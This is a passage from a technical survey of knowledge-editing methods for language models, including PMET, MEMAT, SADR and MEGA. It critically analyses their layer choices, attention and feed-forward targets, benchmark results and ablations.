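Tracing might still help choose layers for a whole class of knowledge, even if it fails for individual facts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, try this with rules from mathematics and physics. They express each of 200 rules as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. One edit changes the geometric mean of two numbers from $\sqrt{a \times b}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$, so the edited model should also describe it as the square root of the sum and answer 5 for 16 and 9.

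They added noise to the rule's subject and traced the FFNs separately for each form. The strongest effects were again at the subject's last token, but in different layers:

| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | about 3–5 | about 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | about 7–9 | about 15–16 |

The editor is a version of MEMIT that makes one shared update to the early layers for formulas and descriptions, and another to the middle layers for instances. Compared with the strongest baseline in each case, it improved "rule understanding", which measures consistency across the three forms, by an average of 50.19 percentage points over the four models, and correct application of the rule to numerical instances by 13.91 points. On LLaMA-3-8B, some baselines had higher edit success.

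The gains are large, but they don't by themselves show that tracing chose the right layers. The baselines edit each form on its own, while the new method updates all three together, which alone could make the answers more consistent. Swapping the two layer ranges, or picking them at random, would test the choice of layers directly. The middle-layer peak in the instance traces may also show where the model does the arithmetic needed to get from 16 and 9 to 5, rather than where it stores another copy of the rule.

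## PMET: separating the attention signal from the feed-forward signal

After choosing which layers to edit, a method needs a target for what the FFNs in those layers should output. MEMIT uses the vector $z$, a new value for the whole residual stream $h^L$ after the last critical layer. Li and colleagues, who developed PMET, object that only part of this stream, the FFN output $m^L$, comes from the matrix that the edit changes. The rest comes from attention and earlier layers. They argue that a target fitted to the whole sum contains information the FFN doesn't need, which makes the update imprecise. This objection applies to MEMIT but not to ROME, which already optimises the FFN output alone.

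MEMIT's update formula uses the gap $z - h^L$, so the FFN only has to add what the stream lacks, not reproduce all of $z$. Suppose the stream is $(5,2)$, of which the FFN contributed $(1,0)$, and $z$ is $(6,4)$. The FFN's output then has to grow by $(1,2)$, regardless of how much of the $(5,2)$ came from attention. The only possible imprecision is in the gap itself, which may include a change that attention should make.

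Li and colleagues first tried optimising the FFN output directly. Occasionally the optimisation stalled before the model gave the new answer, which they attributed to the limited range of states that the FFN output can take. Letting the attention output vary too gave the optimiser a wider range of states to search. If the new answer needs a different attention output, the attention weights might also need to change, so they looked for evidence of whether those weights store facts.

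### Does attention store facts or ways of extracting them?

PMET ran 1,209 factual statements from the ROME paper through GPT-J and examined the last token of each prompt, where the model gathers the information for its answer. At every layer, it compared the residual stream entering the layer, $h^{l-1}$, with the attention output $a^l$, and separately with the FFN output $m^l$.

They used two measures of similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the other measure, they multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 tokens with the highest scores, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two lists:

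$$J = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

If the lists share 25 tokens, they contain 75 different tokens between them, and the similarity is one third.

In the first 15 layers, the states changed a lot as they passed through either component. After layer 15, the FFN's states changed more slowly and gradually settled in one direction, while attention's states kept changing through the last layer. Li and colleagues take this to mean that attention keeps extracting various kinds of knowledge, whereas the FFN mainly extracts its own knowledge. They conclude from this and earlier work on attention that attention stores "certain general knowledge extraction patterns" and only a small amount of factual knowledge, so adding a new fact doesn't require changing the attention weights.

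The measurements fit the first half of this conclusion, that attention extracts information, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues had already supported with interventions. The measurements provide much less evidence about what the attention weights store. An attention output that differs from the incoming stream shows that attention has added something new at this position. The similarity would be low whether attention copied this information from the subject's position or its weights turned the subject into the answer on the way. Geva and colleagues found heads in GPT-J whose weights do turn the subject into the answer.

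Showing that a pattern is "general" would also require comparing attention across facts, for example to see whether the same heads extract the host city of the Olympic Games and of the World Athletics Championships. Li and colleagues instead average over their statements. Their interpretation also relies on their stated hypothesis that similar hidden states contain consistent knowledge.

Also, the contrast between attention and the FFN appears after layer 15 and at the last token of the prompt, whereas PMET edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, using the states at the last token of the subject. In those layers, the two components behaved much alike, even at the last token of the prompt.

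### The algorithm

PMET changes two parts of MEMIT, the target and the way it divides the gap between layers. The update formula is the same. For each new fact, it goes through these steps:

1. At the last critical layer and the subject's last token, add a free vector to each component's output, so that attention gives $a^L + \delta^a$ and the FFN gives $m^L + \delta^m$.
2. Adjust both vectors by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer.
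3. Discard $\delta^a$ and keep $v^m = m^L + \delta^m$ as the target for the FFN.
4. Divide the gap between $v^m$ and the present FFN output among the critical layers, and use MEMIT's least-squares formula to change $W_{out}$ in each one. The attention weights stay as they are.

Step 2 uses ROME's objective, with a weight $\varphi$ on the term that rewards the new answer and a weight $\mu$ on the KL term that limits drift. Li and colleagues begin with $\varphi = 1$ and lower it to 0.1 once the new answer's probability reaches its maximum. They stop when the KL term falls below 0.01. On GPT-J, they allow 30 optimization steps for CounterFact and limit each free vector's norm to three quarters of the original state's norm.

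It isn't obvious that this procedure separates anything. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention and the FFN work in parallel, so within layer $L$ neither component reads the other's output. The layers above receive only the sum

$$h^L + \delta^a + \delta^m$$

and the objective therefore depends only on $\delta^a + \delta^m$. Moving part of one vector into the other leaves the objective unchanged, and the gradients for the two are identical. If both start at zero and use the same learning rate, these two terms alone would keep them equal at every step. Only the norm limits, or any penalty on size, can make them differ. Nothing in the objective makes $\delta^m$ the part of the new fact that belongs in the FFN.

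A more modest reading, that the second vector allows a larger push, fits the equations better. Optimising $\delta^m$ alone limits the push to three quarters of the norm of the FFN output, which could be why the optimisation sometimes stalled. But in that case, step 3 discards part of the push that was needed. If the model required a push of $(2,4)$ and the two vectors supplied $(1,2)$ each, the FFN target would contain half of the push. Since PMET edits nearly always succeed, either a later part of the procedure makes up for the loss or the optimised push is larger than an edit requires.

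### Spreading by the square root

MEMIT gives layer $l$ a fraction $1/(L-l+1)$ of the gap that remains. PMET replaces the denominator with its square root:

$$R^l = \frac{V - WK}{\sqrt{L-l+1}}$$

The columns of $V$ are the targets $v^m$ for the batch, and those of $WK$ are the FFN's current outputs. Li and colleagues chose the square root so that more information would reach the layers furthest from the target. The shares for GPT-J's six critical layers are as follows, assuming each layer makes its full assigned change and the algorithm remeasures the gap after every layer.

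| Layer | MEMIT: fraction of remaining gap | MEMIT: share of original gap | PMET: fraction of remaining gap | PMET: share of original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 17% | 0.41 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.45 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 17% | 0.50 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 17% | 0.58 | 9% |
| 7 | 0.50 | 17% | 0.71 | 5% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 17% | 1.00 | 2% |

At layer 4, for instance, 59% of the gap remains, and PMET assigns 45% of that to the layer, or 26% of the original gap. Layers 3 and 4 together account for two thirds of the change.

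Li, Li and colleagues (2023) don't explicitly state that PMET measures the gap again after each layer, and their formula uses the original weights, as if the gap were fixed. But they write that PMET follows the same steps as MEMIT, and the notes to their released code describe it as based on MEMIT. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe MEMIT as measuring the gap again after each layer. If the gap were fixed, PMET's six fractions would add up to 3.64 times the intended change and MEMIT's to 2.45 times, so repeated measurement is the more plausible reading.

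The other condition, that each layer makes the full change assigned to it, is less realistic. The least-squares formula balances new associations against old ones, so a layer usually makes a smaller change. If each layer made half its assigned change, MEMIT would finish with 23% of the gap still open and PMET with 11%. The square root gives early layers larger shares, which leaves more chances to correct the shortfall and is a reason to expect stronger edits.

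A change made in an early layer also doesn't reach the last edited layer intact, because the layers in between respond to it. Liu and colleagues measured this with MEMIT on Llama 3, making 2,000 CounterFact edits in layers 4 to 8. They compared the vector that the edit added at each layer with the resulting change at layer 8. The cosine similarity was 0.72 for layer 7, 0.54 for layer 6, 0.41 for layer 5 and 0.34 for layer 4, an angle of about 70 degrees. They also prove that the direction is preserved exactly only if the added vector is an eigenvector of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes at one layer alter another, and there is no particular reason why it should be. Square-root spreading puts the most weight on the layers where this distortion is worst.

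PMET has a further complication because its target is an FFN output. In MEMIT, the target is for the stream, so a vector added to the stream at layer 3 counts directly towards it. In PMET's formula, that vector counts only if it changes the output of the FFN at layer 8. If that FFN barely responds, the measured gap barely shrinks, and each later layer adds its fraction of nearly the full gap. The total could then approach the 3.64 from the fixed-gap calculation. This overshoot might compensate for discarding $\delta^a$, but the published results don't show whether it occurs.

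Some of the same researchers later examined how much of an edit's effect is lost when MEMIT spreads it across layers. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the share of the edit that MEMIT would assign to one layer, added it to that layer's FFN output without changing any weights, and measured how much the probability of the new object rose. They used 200 CounterFact records and three models. The rise was close to 1 at the last critical layer, below 0.7 at every other layer, and below 0.1 at the first. When they optimised a separate vector for each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

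This is a severe test for the evenly spread shares, because one sixth of a push isn't supposed to change the answer by itself. The low score at the first layer is therefore partly due to the small size of its share. But the directions also differ, and the further a layer was from the last one, the less its spread target resembled the target optimised for that layer. PMET's square root makes the early shares larger but doesn't change their direction.

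### What PMET gains on the benchmarks

Li and colleagues made 10,000 edits in one batch. "Locality" in this table means other-subject locality, although the zsRE test uses an unrelated question.

| Model and benchmark | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| | PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
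| GPT-NeoX, CounterFact | Unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| | PMET | 98.4 | 89.4 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | Unedited | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| | MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |
| | PMET | 96.9 | 90.6 | 26.7 |

On CounterFact, PMET's main improvement over MEMIT is in generalisation, which rises by 4.2 points on GPT-J and 7.2 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Locality falls by 2.3 points on GPT-J. It falls by only half a point on GPT-NeoX, well within MEMIT's confidence interval of ±1.4, but fluency on that model drops from 606.4 to 598.1. The harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and locality rises from 85.8 to 86.2 on GPT-J and from 82.0 to 84.3 on GPT-NeoX. Li and colleagues also compared the two methods on GPT-J at 17 batch sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000 edits, and PMET did better on every measure except locality.

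The paper reports an average gain in "reliability" of 3.3%. This is the mean of the four improvements in edit success and generalisation across the two models, and it excludes locality, where PMET did worse. On zsRE, the corresponding figure of 0.4% is the mean of all three measures, and only the gain in generalisation is clearly larger than the confidence intervals.

The GPT-J comparison is harder to interpret because the methods used different values of $\lambda$, the multiplier that protects old associations. MEMIT used 15,000, while PMET used 6,000 on CounterFact and 4,500 on zsRE. Lowering $\lambda$ in MEMIT improves success and generalisation but reduces locality. PMET's results differ from MEMIT's in the same way, so part of its 4.2-point advantage may come from $\lambda$ and not from either of its new ideas.

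Li, Wang and colleagues later ran both methods again on three models. The next table gives PMET's score minus MEMIT's for batch editing.

| Benchmark | Model | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | +0.9 | +5.3 | −2.6 |
| | Llama 3 (8B) | +3.5 | +12.1 | −6.5 |
| | GPT-2 XL | +1.5 | +4.6 | −3.6 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | −6.7 | −6.4 | −0.8 |
| | Llama 3 (8B) | −3.1 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
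| | GPT-2 XL | −2.2 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

The MEMIT runs used 10,000 edits. The paper lists the PMET runs separately and doesn't repeat the number, but the scores of the unedited models match. On CounterFact, PMET again generalises better than MEMIT and disturbs other subjects more in all three models. On zsRE, PMET now scores worse than MEMIT on every measure. Most of the reversal on GPT-J comes from a fall in PMET's edit success, from 96.9% to 89.2%, while MEMIT's hardly changed. PMET's original settings for zsRE differed from those for CounterFact in $\lambda$, learning rate and number of steps, so the choice of settings could explain the reversal.

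PMET's clear gains are also limited to CounterFact's looser definition of success. Under the stricter definition that zsRE uses, the original paper found almost no gain, and the later paper found a loss.

In May 2024, Lut-hub (2024) reported in *Suggestions for PMET Method on Llama* a fault in the version of PMET included in EasyEdit, a widely used knowledge-editing toolkit. Llama's tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker before the new answer. EasyEdit's version of MEMIT removes this marker, but its version of PMET left it in and so attached it to the end of the question. In an example edit to make "German" the native language of Christiane Cohendy, "German" had a probability of 0.13% with PMET and 8% with MEMIT after the first few optimisation steps. A maintainer promised a correction. Comparisons that used the faulty version on Llama models may understate what PMET can do.

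These scores don't measure whether a model can reason with an edited fact. Li and colleagues define an edit broadly, so that it covers everything the fact implies about its subject. For example, if the Forbidden City is in Beijing, someone visiting it from New York must fly to Beijing. They acknowledge that the benchmarks use paraphrases instead of such implications. They also write that models edited with PMET or MEMIT can't reason with the new facts.

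### How much comes from the separation

The ablations remove or change one part of PMET at a time, which helps show how much of the gain comes from each part. Each cell in this table gives generalisation and then locality for CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| Version | 1,000 edits | 5,623 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 96.1 / 80.1 | 94.5 / 74.2 | 92.8 / 71.4 |
| Even spreading | 86.7 / 82.2 | 82.2 / 79.4 | 78.4 / 77.3 |
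| Without $\delta^a$ | 96.6 / 79.1 | 95.0 / 72.0 | 89.0 / 71.6 |
| Attention weights edited too | 96.8 / 78.9 | 96.0 / 70.8 | 93.5 / 68.6 |

How the update is spread across layers has by far the largest effect. At 10,000 edits, replacing the square root with MEMIT's even spreading lowers generalisation by 14.4 points and edit success by 2.8 points, but raises locality by 5.9 points. The pattern is similar with fewer edits. Li and colleagues also found that the weight changes were much larger with the square root than with even spreading. These larger changes carry over better to paraphrases but do more damage elsewhere.

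With even spreading, PMET divides the gap by the same rule as MEMIT, so comparing the two is useful. At 10,000 edits, this version of PMET reaches 96.7% edit success, 78.4% generalisation and 77.3% locality, against 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% for MEMIT. So optimising the components separately, without the square root, makes the edits weaker than MEMIT's, even though the lower $\lambda$ should have made them stronger. One would expect weaker edits if discarding $\delta^a$ removes part of the push. On these numbers, the separation accounts for none of PMET's gain in generalisation over MEMIT, and the square root raises generalisation by more than the separation lowers it.

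The PMET paper doesn't test MEMIT with square-root spreading and the same $\lambda$ as PMET, so its results don't rule out that MEMIT would do just as well with these two changes.

Removing $\delta^a$ tests only whether PMET benefits from optimising the attention output alongside the FFN output. Li and colleagues conclude that it does. At 10,000 edits, leaving it out lowers generalisation by 3.8 points, about as much as PMET's lead over MEMIT. But at 1,000 and 5,623 edits, leaving it out raises generalisation by half a point and lowers locality by 1.0 and 2.2 points respectively. Edit success falls by 0.2 to 0.6 points across all three sizes. Because the effect on generalisation changes sign between 5,623 and 10,000 edits, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these runs, the results are weak evidence for a general account of what attention contributes.

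The size of the weight changes supports the same conclusion. PMET's changes were the smallest of the three versions that used the square root, and they also gave the best overall score. Li and colleagues infer from this that PMET's updates are the most accurate. But they describe the three sizes as very close, as one would expect if $\delta^a$ has only a small effect on what the FFN learns.

A later experiment suggests that discarding $\delta^a$ can matter when fewer layers store the edit. Li, Wang and colleagues proposed BLUE, which stops spreading the edit and changes only the first and last critical layers, each with a target optimised for that layer. In batch editing of GPT-J on CounterFact, BLUE raised MEMIT's generalisation from 87.1% to 97.4% but lowered its locality from 74.1% to 64.9%. With PMET, generalisation fell from 92.5% to 87.2%, while locality rose from 71.4% to 73.3%. Li,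 Wang and colleagues suspect that PMET's square root had already preserved more of the edit, which left less to gain. They also suggest that PMET optimises attention but stores changes only in the FFNs, and that two layers may be too few to hold the whole edit.

For the last row of the ablation table, Li and colleagues kept $\delta^a$ and used it as a target for the attention output matrix, just as they used $\delta^m$ for the FFN. At 10,000 edits, this raised generalisation by 0.7 points and lowered locality by 2.8 points. The pattern was the same at the other edit counts, and locality fell most, by 3.4 points, at 5,623 edits. Li and colleagues suggest that changing the attention weights makes the model better at extracting facts like the edited one and worse at extracting unrelated facts.

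This result supports leaving the attention weights unedited better than the similarity analysis does, because it measures the effect of editing them. But it applies to PMET's way of dividing the change between the two components, which the objective leaves arbitrary. Poor locality after an attention edit also doesn't show that attention weights store few facts. The edit would do widespread damage if it changed extraction patterns that many facts share, but it would also do so if it overwrote a matrix full of individual facts.

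## Whether the attention path should be edited too

PMET optimises a change to the attention output and then discards it, because editing attention as well as the FFN reduced locality more than it improved generalisation. This result comes from one ablation, on GPT-J and CounterFact, and later work on attention includes evidence both for and against editing it. Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "attention weights", which can mean the attention matrices, fixed in training, or the attention pattern, the proportions in which a head draws on earlier positions in a given prompt. An FFN edit does not change the matrices, but it can change the pattern, because the heads compute the pattern from the residual stream, which the edit alters.

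The simplest argument against editing the attention matrices is that FFN edits already succeed almost every time on the edited prompt, so an attention edit is worth making only if it improves generalisation, locality or portability. In favour of editing them, attention knockout showed that the answer depends on attention to the subject, and some heads map a subject directly to the answer. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) recommended studying attention after finding that editing methods couldn't make a fact hold from both its entity side and its relation side.

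*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) proposes editing both attention and the FFN. In its causal traces of Qwen2.5-7B, attention's contribution to recall peaks in the first five layers and then falls quickly. The paper takes this as a sign that attention, like the FFN, may work as a key-value memory. But the early peak may only mean that attention is combining the words of the subject's name, a possibility that Meng and colleagues raised for GPT-J. Restoring early attention outputs would repair that combination even if the attention matrices held no facts.

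### MEMAT: a correction to sixteen heads

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, keep MEMIT's FFN update and add small corrections to a few attention heads. They wanted edits made in one language to hold in another, so they translated CounterFact into Catalan, which left 11,229 usable records in both languages. Their model was Àguila-7B, which has 6.85 billion parameters. The method, MEMAT, has three steps:

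1. Insert a batch of facts with MEMIT, in one language.
2. Run the edited model on each statement twice, once ending with the old object and once with the new one, and record every head's output at the last token. For each head, train a small classifier to tell the two endings apart from that output alone. Keep the 16 heads whose classifiers do best on held-out facts.
3. Add a free vector $\omega^h$ to the output of each chosen head, and adjust the 16 vectors together by gradient descent over all the facts.

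Step 2 can use the same language as step 1 or the other one. A head whose output carried no relevant information would score 50%, and the best heads scored between 78.1% and 82.2%, depending on the languages. The objective in step 3 is ROME's, plus a penalty on the size of each correction relative to the head's normal output. With the corrections in place, a layer's attention output is

$$\tilde a = \sum_h \big(\text{head}^h + \omega^h\big)\,W_O^h$$

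where $W_O^h$ projects head $h$ back into the residual stream. Since $\omega^h$ is the same for every prompt, MEMAT in effect adds one constant vector to the attention output of each affected layer. A constant can't hold a thousand different answers. Whatever MEMAT gains, it doesn't gain by storing the new facts in attention.

The table gives results in English after 1,000 edits in Catalan, with MEMAT's heads also tuned in Catalan. Each cell gives the score under the looser definition of success, then under the stricter one.

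| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Other-subject locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.5 / 0.3 | 30.4 / 0.3 | 73.9 / 9.8 |
| PMET | 80.4 / 41.7 | 72.5 / 23.2 | 73.9 / 13.2 |
| MEMIT | 88.8 / 45.2 | 84.0 / 33.4 | 71.8 / 8.8 |
| MEMAT | 90.3 / 51.6 | 86.2 / 39.3 | 72.7 / 11.5 |
| MEMAT, corrections from other facts | 89.8 / 54.5 | 85.7 / 42.9 | 73.7 / 13.7 |

MEMAT leads MEMIT by one or two points under the looser definition, barely outside the confidence intervals, and by about six points in edit success and generalisation under the stricter one. Tuning the heads in English raised strict edit success further, to 57.6%, but English was also the test language. MEMAT also helps within a single language, raising strict generalisation from 52.0% to 62.2% when everything was in English.

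For the last row, Tamayo and colleagues tuned the corrections on one set of facts, then added them to a model that MEMIT had edited with a different set. The corrections worked at least as well by the stricter definition. The same vectors, tuned on 1,000 facts, also improved on MEMIT at every batch size from about a hundred edits to 10,000. Tamayo and colleagues infer that the corrections improve the model's understanding of knowledge it already has.

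The locality scores suggest a less specific effect. With the reused corrections, the model gives the right answer for unedited subjects more often than it did before any editing, in both English (13.7% against 9.8%) and Catalan (16.8% against 13.0%). Protection from an edit's side effects could at best restore these scores to their original level. Perhaps the constant vectors make the model more likely to complete a CounterFact prompt with a plain fact instead of another word that would also fit. Adding them to the unedited model would test this. A comparison with 16 random heads would show whether the classifiers in step 2 matter.

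The gains across languages also depend on English and Catalan sharing an alphabet and many names. MEMIT computes its key from the subject's last token, and Tamayo and colleagues found that its edits carried over much less well when the two languages split the subject into different tokens. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out how much of a ROME edit made for a key $k_1$ reaches the key $k_2$ of the same subject in another language:

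$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^T C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^T C^{-1} k_1}$$

This product also determines ROME's side effects on other subjects, but here a high value is desirable. In Llama 3.1 with English edits, $\alpha$ peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The part of the edit that reaches the other language also often points the wrong way, because the change that language needs is largely perpendicular to the one the edit supplies. With AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that confines its updates to directions the old keys don't use, edit success on CounterFact was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German and 54.1% in Urdu. Applying the same correction to every fact can't make up for the missing signal, which is specific to each fact.

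### After an edit, heads attend too much to the subject

Other work leaves the heads unedited and studies how an FFN edit affects their attention patterns. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested single edits on 1,683 facts, using prompts that contain the edited subject. For an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, one test measures other-relation locality with prompts such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The other uses prompts that state the new fact and then begin a sentence about a different subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

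ROME on GPT-J did very badly on both. Other-relation locality fell from 79.7% to 11.9%, and on these prompts the model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%. It tends to give New York as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. The score on CounterFact's usual locality test, which names only the other subject, dropped by just two points.

To find where the error enters, Wang and colleagues reversed causal tracing. They ran the unedited model on the Louvre prompts and overwrote some of its internal states with those of the edited model. The whole edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 points. Copying FFN outputs from six layers lowered it by up to 4.59 points, mostly near the edited layer, as expected. Copying attention outputs at the last token from six middle-to-upper layers also lowered it, by up to 3.74 points, even though the edit hadn't changed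 any attention matrix.

Editing had changed the heads' attention patterns. The wrong answer was more probable when the pattern at the prompt's last token differed more from the unedited model's, with correlations of 0.49 on the Louvre test and 0.62 on the other-relation test. Extra attention to the subject's last token predicted the error better than shifts towards other tokens did, and the largest shift in any one head predicted it better than the sum over all heads. These correlations could arise merely because stronger edits change everything at once. To test whether the attention patterns contributed to the error, Wang and colleagues imposed the unedited model's patterns on ten consecutive layers of the edited one. In the best window of layers, this reduced the new object's probability by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other.

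The explanation of why ROME disturbs other facts about the same subject has two stages. First, the edited matrix returns the altered value whatever the relation. Second, the resulting vector draws more attention than the old one did, so the heads carry more of it to the end of the prompt. Restoring the old attention pattern leaves the altered vector in place but greatly reduces the damage to those other facts.

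Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a term to the objective that ROME, MEMIT and PMET use to find the target vector $z$:

$$\gamma \sum_l \sum_{h \in H_l} D_{KL}\big(A_{l,h}\,\big\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}\big)$$

$A_{l,h}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the last token before the edit, and $A^z_{l,h}$ is the pattern with $z$ in place. The set $H_l$ contains only the heads that, with $z$ in place, give the subject's last token more attention than any head in that layer gave it before. If the previous maximum was 0.3, a head that rises from 0.05 to 0.25 is not penalized, but one that rises to 0.5 is. Restraining every head gave worse edits and worse locality. SADR changes no attention matrix, and its penalty applies only while the method is searching for $z$.

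These are the results for GPT-J. The last column is the Louvre test.

| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Other-subject locality | Other-relation locality | Other subject after the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.9 | 17.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| ROME + SADR | 99.8 | 96.4 | 80.9 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 99.6 | 95.5 | 81.4 | 25.8 | 38.0 |
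| MEMIT + SADR | 99.5 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 |
| PMET | 99.4 | 92.7 | 81.5 | 27.7 | 39.8 |
| PMET + SADR | 99.1 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 33.3 | 47.5 |

SADR recovers part of the lost locality but lowers generalisation by two to four points. Weakening ROME in other ways, such as using fewer optimisation steps or a stronger drift penalty, gave a worse trade-off. Even with SADR, two thirds of the other-relation answers remain wrong. On Llama 3, SADR raised ROME's other-relation locality from 29.4% to 47.7%, compared with 92.7% before editing. Keeping attention out of the FFN target, as PMET does, doesn't prevent the problem either. PMET's other-relation locality is hardly better than MEMIT's on GPT-J and much worse on GPT-NeoX (12.3% against 35.2%).

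The fall in generalisation suggests that some of the extra attention is useful. The last token also has to pick up the new value when the prompt is a paraphrase, and a penalty based only on the attention pattern can't distinguish a paraphrase from a question about the tower's colour.

### MEGA: comparing edits that succeed with edits that fail

Causal tracing is done on a model before an edit, whereas Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compare successful and failed edits after they are made. They studied GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 (7B) with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt. For each method, they analysed about 50 successes and 50 failures, all on facts the unedited model knew. At the last token of each prompt, they measured how much each layer's attention and FFN outputs directly raised or lowered the log-probability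 of an answer, then subtracted the same score for the unedited model.

The pattern was similar for all four methods. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the increased support for the new answer. The FFNs contributed almost nothing to this increase in GPT-2 XL and a little in LLaMA 2. Attention and the FFNs together suppressed the old answer, mainly in the middle layers.

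For ROME and MEMIT, part of this follows from the architecture. They write the new value at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt, so a score measured at the prompt's last token had to attribute much of the effect to attention. The depth at which this happens and the difference from failed edits are more informative. It is also less obvious that FFNs would suppress the old answer, because these must be mostly FFNs that the edit never changed, responding to an altered residual stream.

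Cao and colleagues then built an editor, MEGA, that intervenes where the scores had changed. MEGA steers activations and changes no weights. For each fact it does the following:

1. Collect activations at the last token for many paraphrased prompts, some representing the present behaviour and some the desired one.
2. Compress them to 512 dimensions and fit a linear map that carries the first set of activations onto the second.
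3. At inference, apply the map to the residual stream just after attention has added its output, in a range of middle-to-late layers, but only if a scope detector judges that the prompt is close enough to the edited fact.

MEGA takes the map and the detector from SAKE, an earlier method that steers only the final layer. MEGA leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the edit lasts only while the software applies the map.

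The scores below are percentages from 120 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. The "doubt" prompts argue against the new fact before asking about it again, and the second kind does so more forcefully.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | Doubt 1 | Doubt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100 | 80 | 86 | 36 | 7 |
| | MEMIT | 81 | 45 | 99 | 25 | 3 |
| | SAKE | 99 | 85 | 83 | 99 | 99 |
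| | MEGA | 99 | 93 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA 2 | ROME | 100 | 81 | 91 | 3 | 41 |
| | MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 94 | 12 | 54 |
| | SAKE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 92 | 96 |
| | MEGA | 99 | 91 | 89 | 100 | 97 |

Over all five measures on LLaMA 2, MEGA averages 95% and MEMIT 69%. They are within a point of each other over the first three, so nearly all of MEGA's lead comes from the doubt prompts. SAKE does almost as well on those prompts, which suggests that the advantage comes from steering in general. Steering acts on the last token, after the model has read the objection, so the objection does little to weaken it. The locality score on LLaMA 2 also seems to depend mainly on the scope detector. It was 88.8% for every component that Cao and colleagues tried steering, even FFN outputs, where steering almost never produced the new answer.

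The second benchmark, the Popular subset of RippleEdits, tests whether the model also updates facts that follow from the edit. Suppose the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The first composition test asks for the profession of Prince's sibling. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, and the second test asks for the sibling of that label's founder.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Composition 1 | Composition 2 | Other-relation locality | Aliases |
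|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96 | 22 | 0 | 27 | 53 |
| | MEMIT | 55 | 24 | 0 | 38 | 22 |
| | SAKE | 45 | 60 | 35 | 38 | 70 |
| | MEGA | 80 | 28 | 45 | 32 | 64 |
| LLaMA 2 | ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 53 | 73 |
| | MEMIT | 98 | 18 | 3 | 41 | 79 |
| | SAKE | 47 | 13 | 24 | 48 | 63 |
| | MEGA | 82 | 7 | 25 | 33 | 64 |

Here MEGA averages 50% in GPT-2 XL, only tying with SAKE, and 42% in LLaMA 2, behind ROME (50%) and MEMIT (48%). Its locality on other relations is poor in both models, probably because "the mother of Prince" is close enough to "the sibling of Prince" to trigger the detector.

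The ablations partly support the attribution. When Cao and colleagues steered only attention outputs in GPT-2 XL, layers 15 to 40 averaged 93% on CounterFact, while layers 0 to 25 averaged only 54%. Steering FFN outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 3% of cases. But when they steered the residual stream after attention, layers 31 to 47 did exactly as well as layers 15 to 40, so the precise range hardly mattered as long as it wasn't early. On Popular, steering the residual stream without singling out attention averaged 56% in GPT-2 XL, better than MEGA's 50%. Cao and colleagues kept the attention version because it reflects their hypothesis most directly. FFN steering failed at the last token, but edits to FFN weights act at the subject, so this failure isn't evidence against them.

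### When the model reaches the subject too late

ROME and MEMIT almost never pass the second composition test, in which the prompt doesn't name the edited subject. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. After an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, a model says Hartford when asked directly, but still says Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

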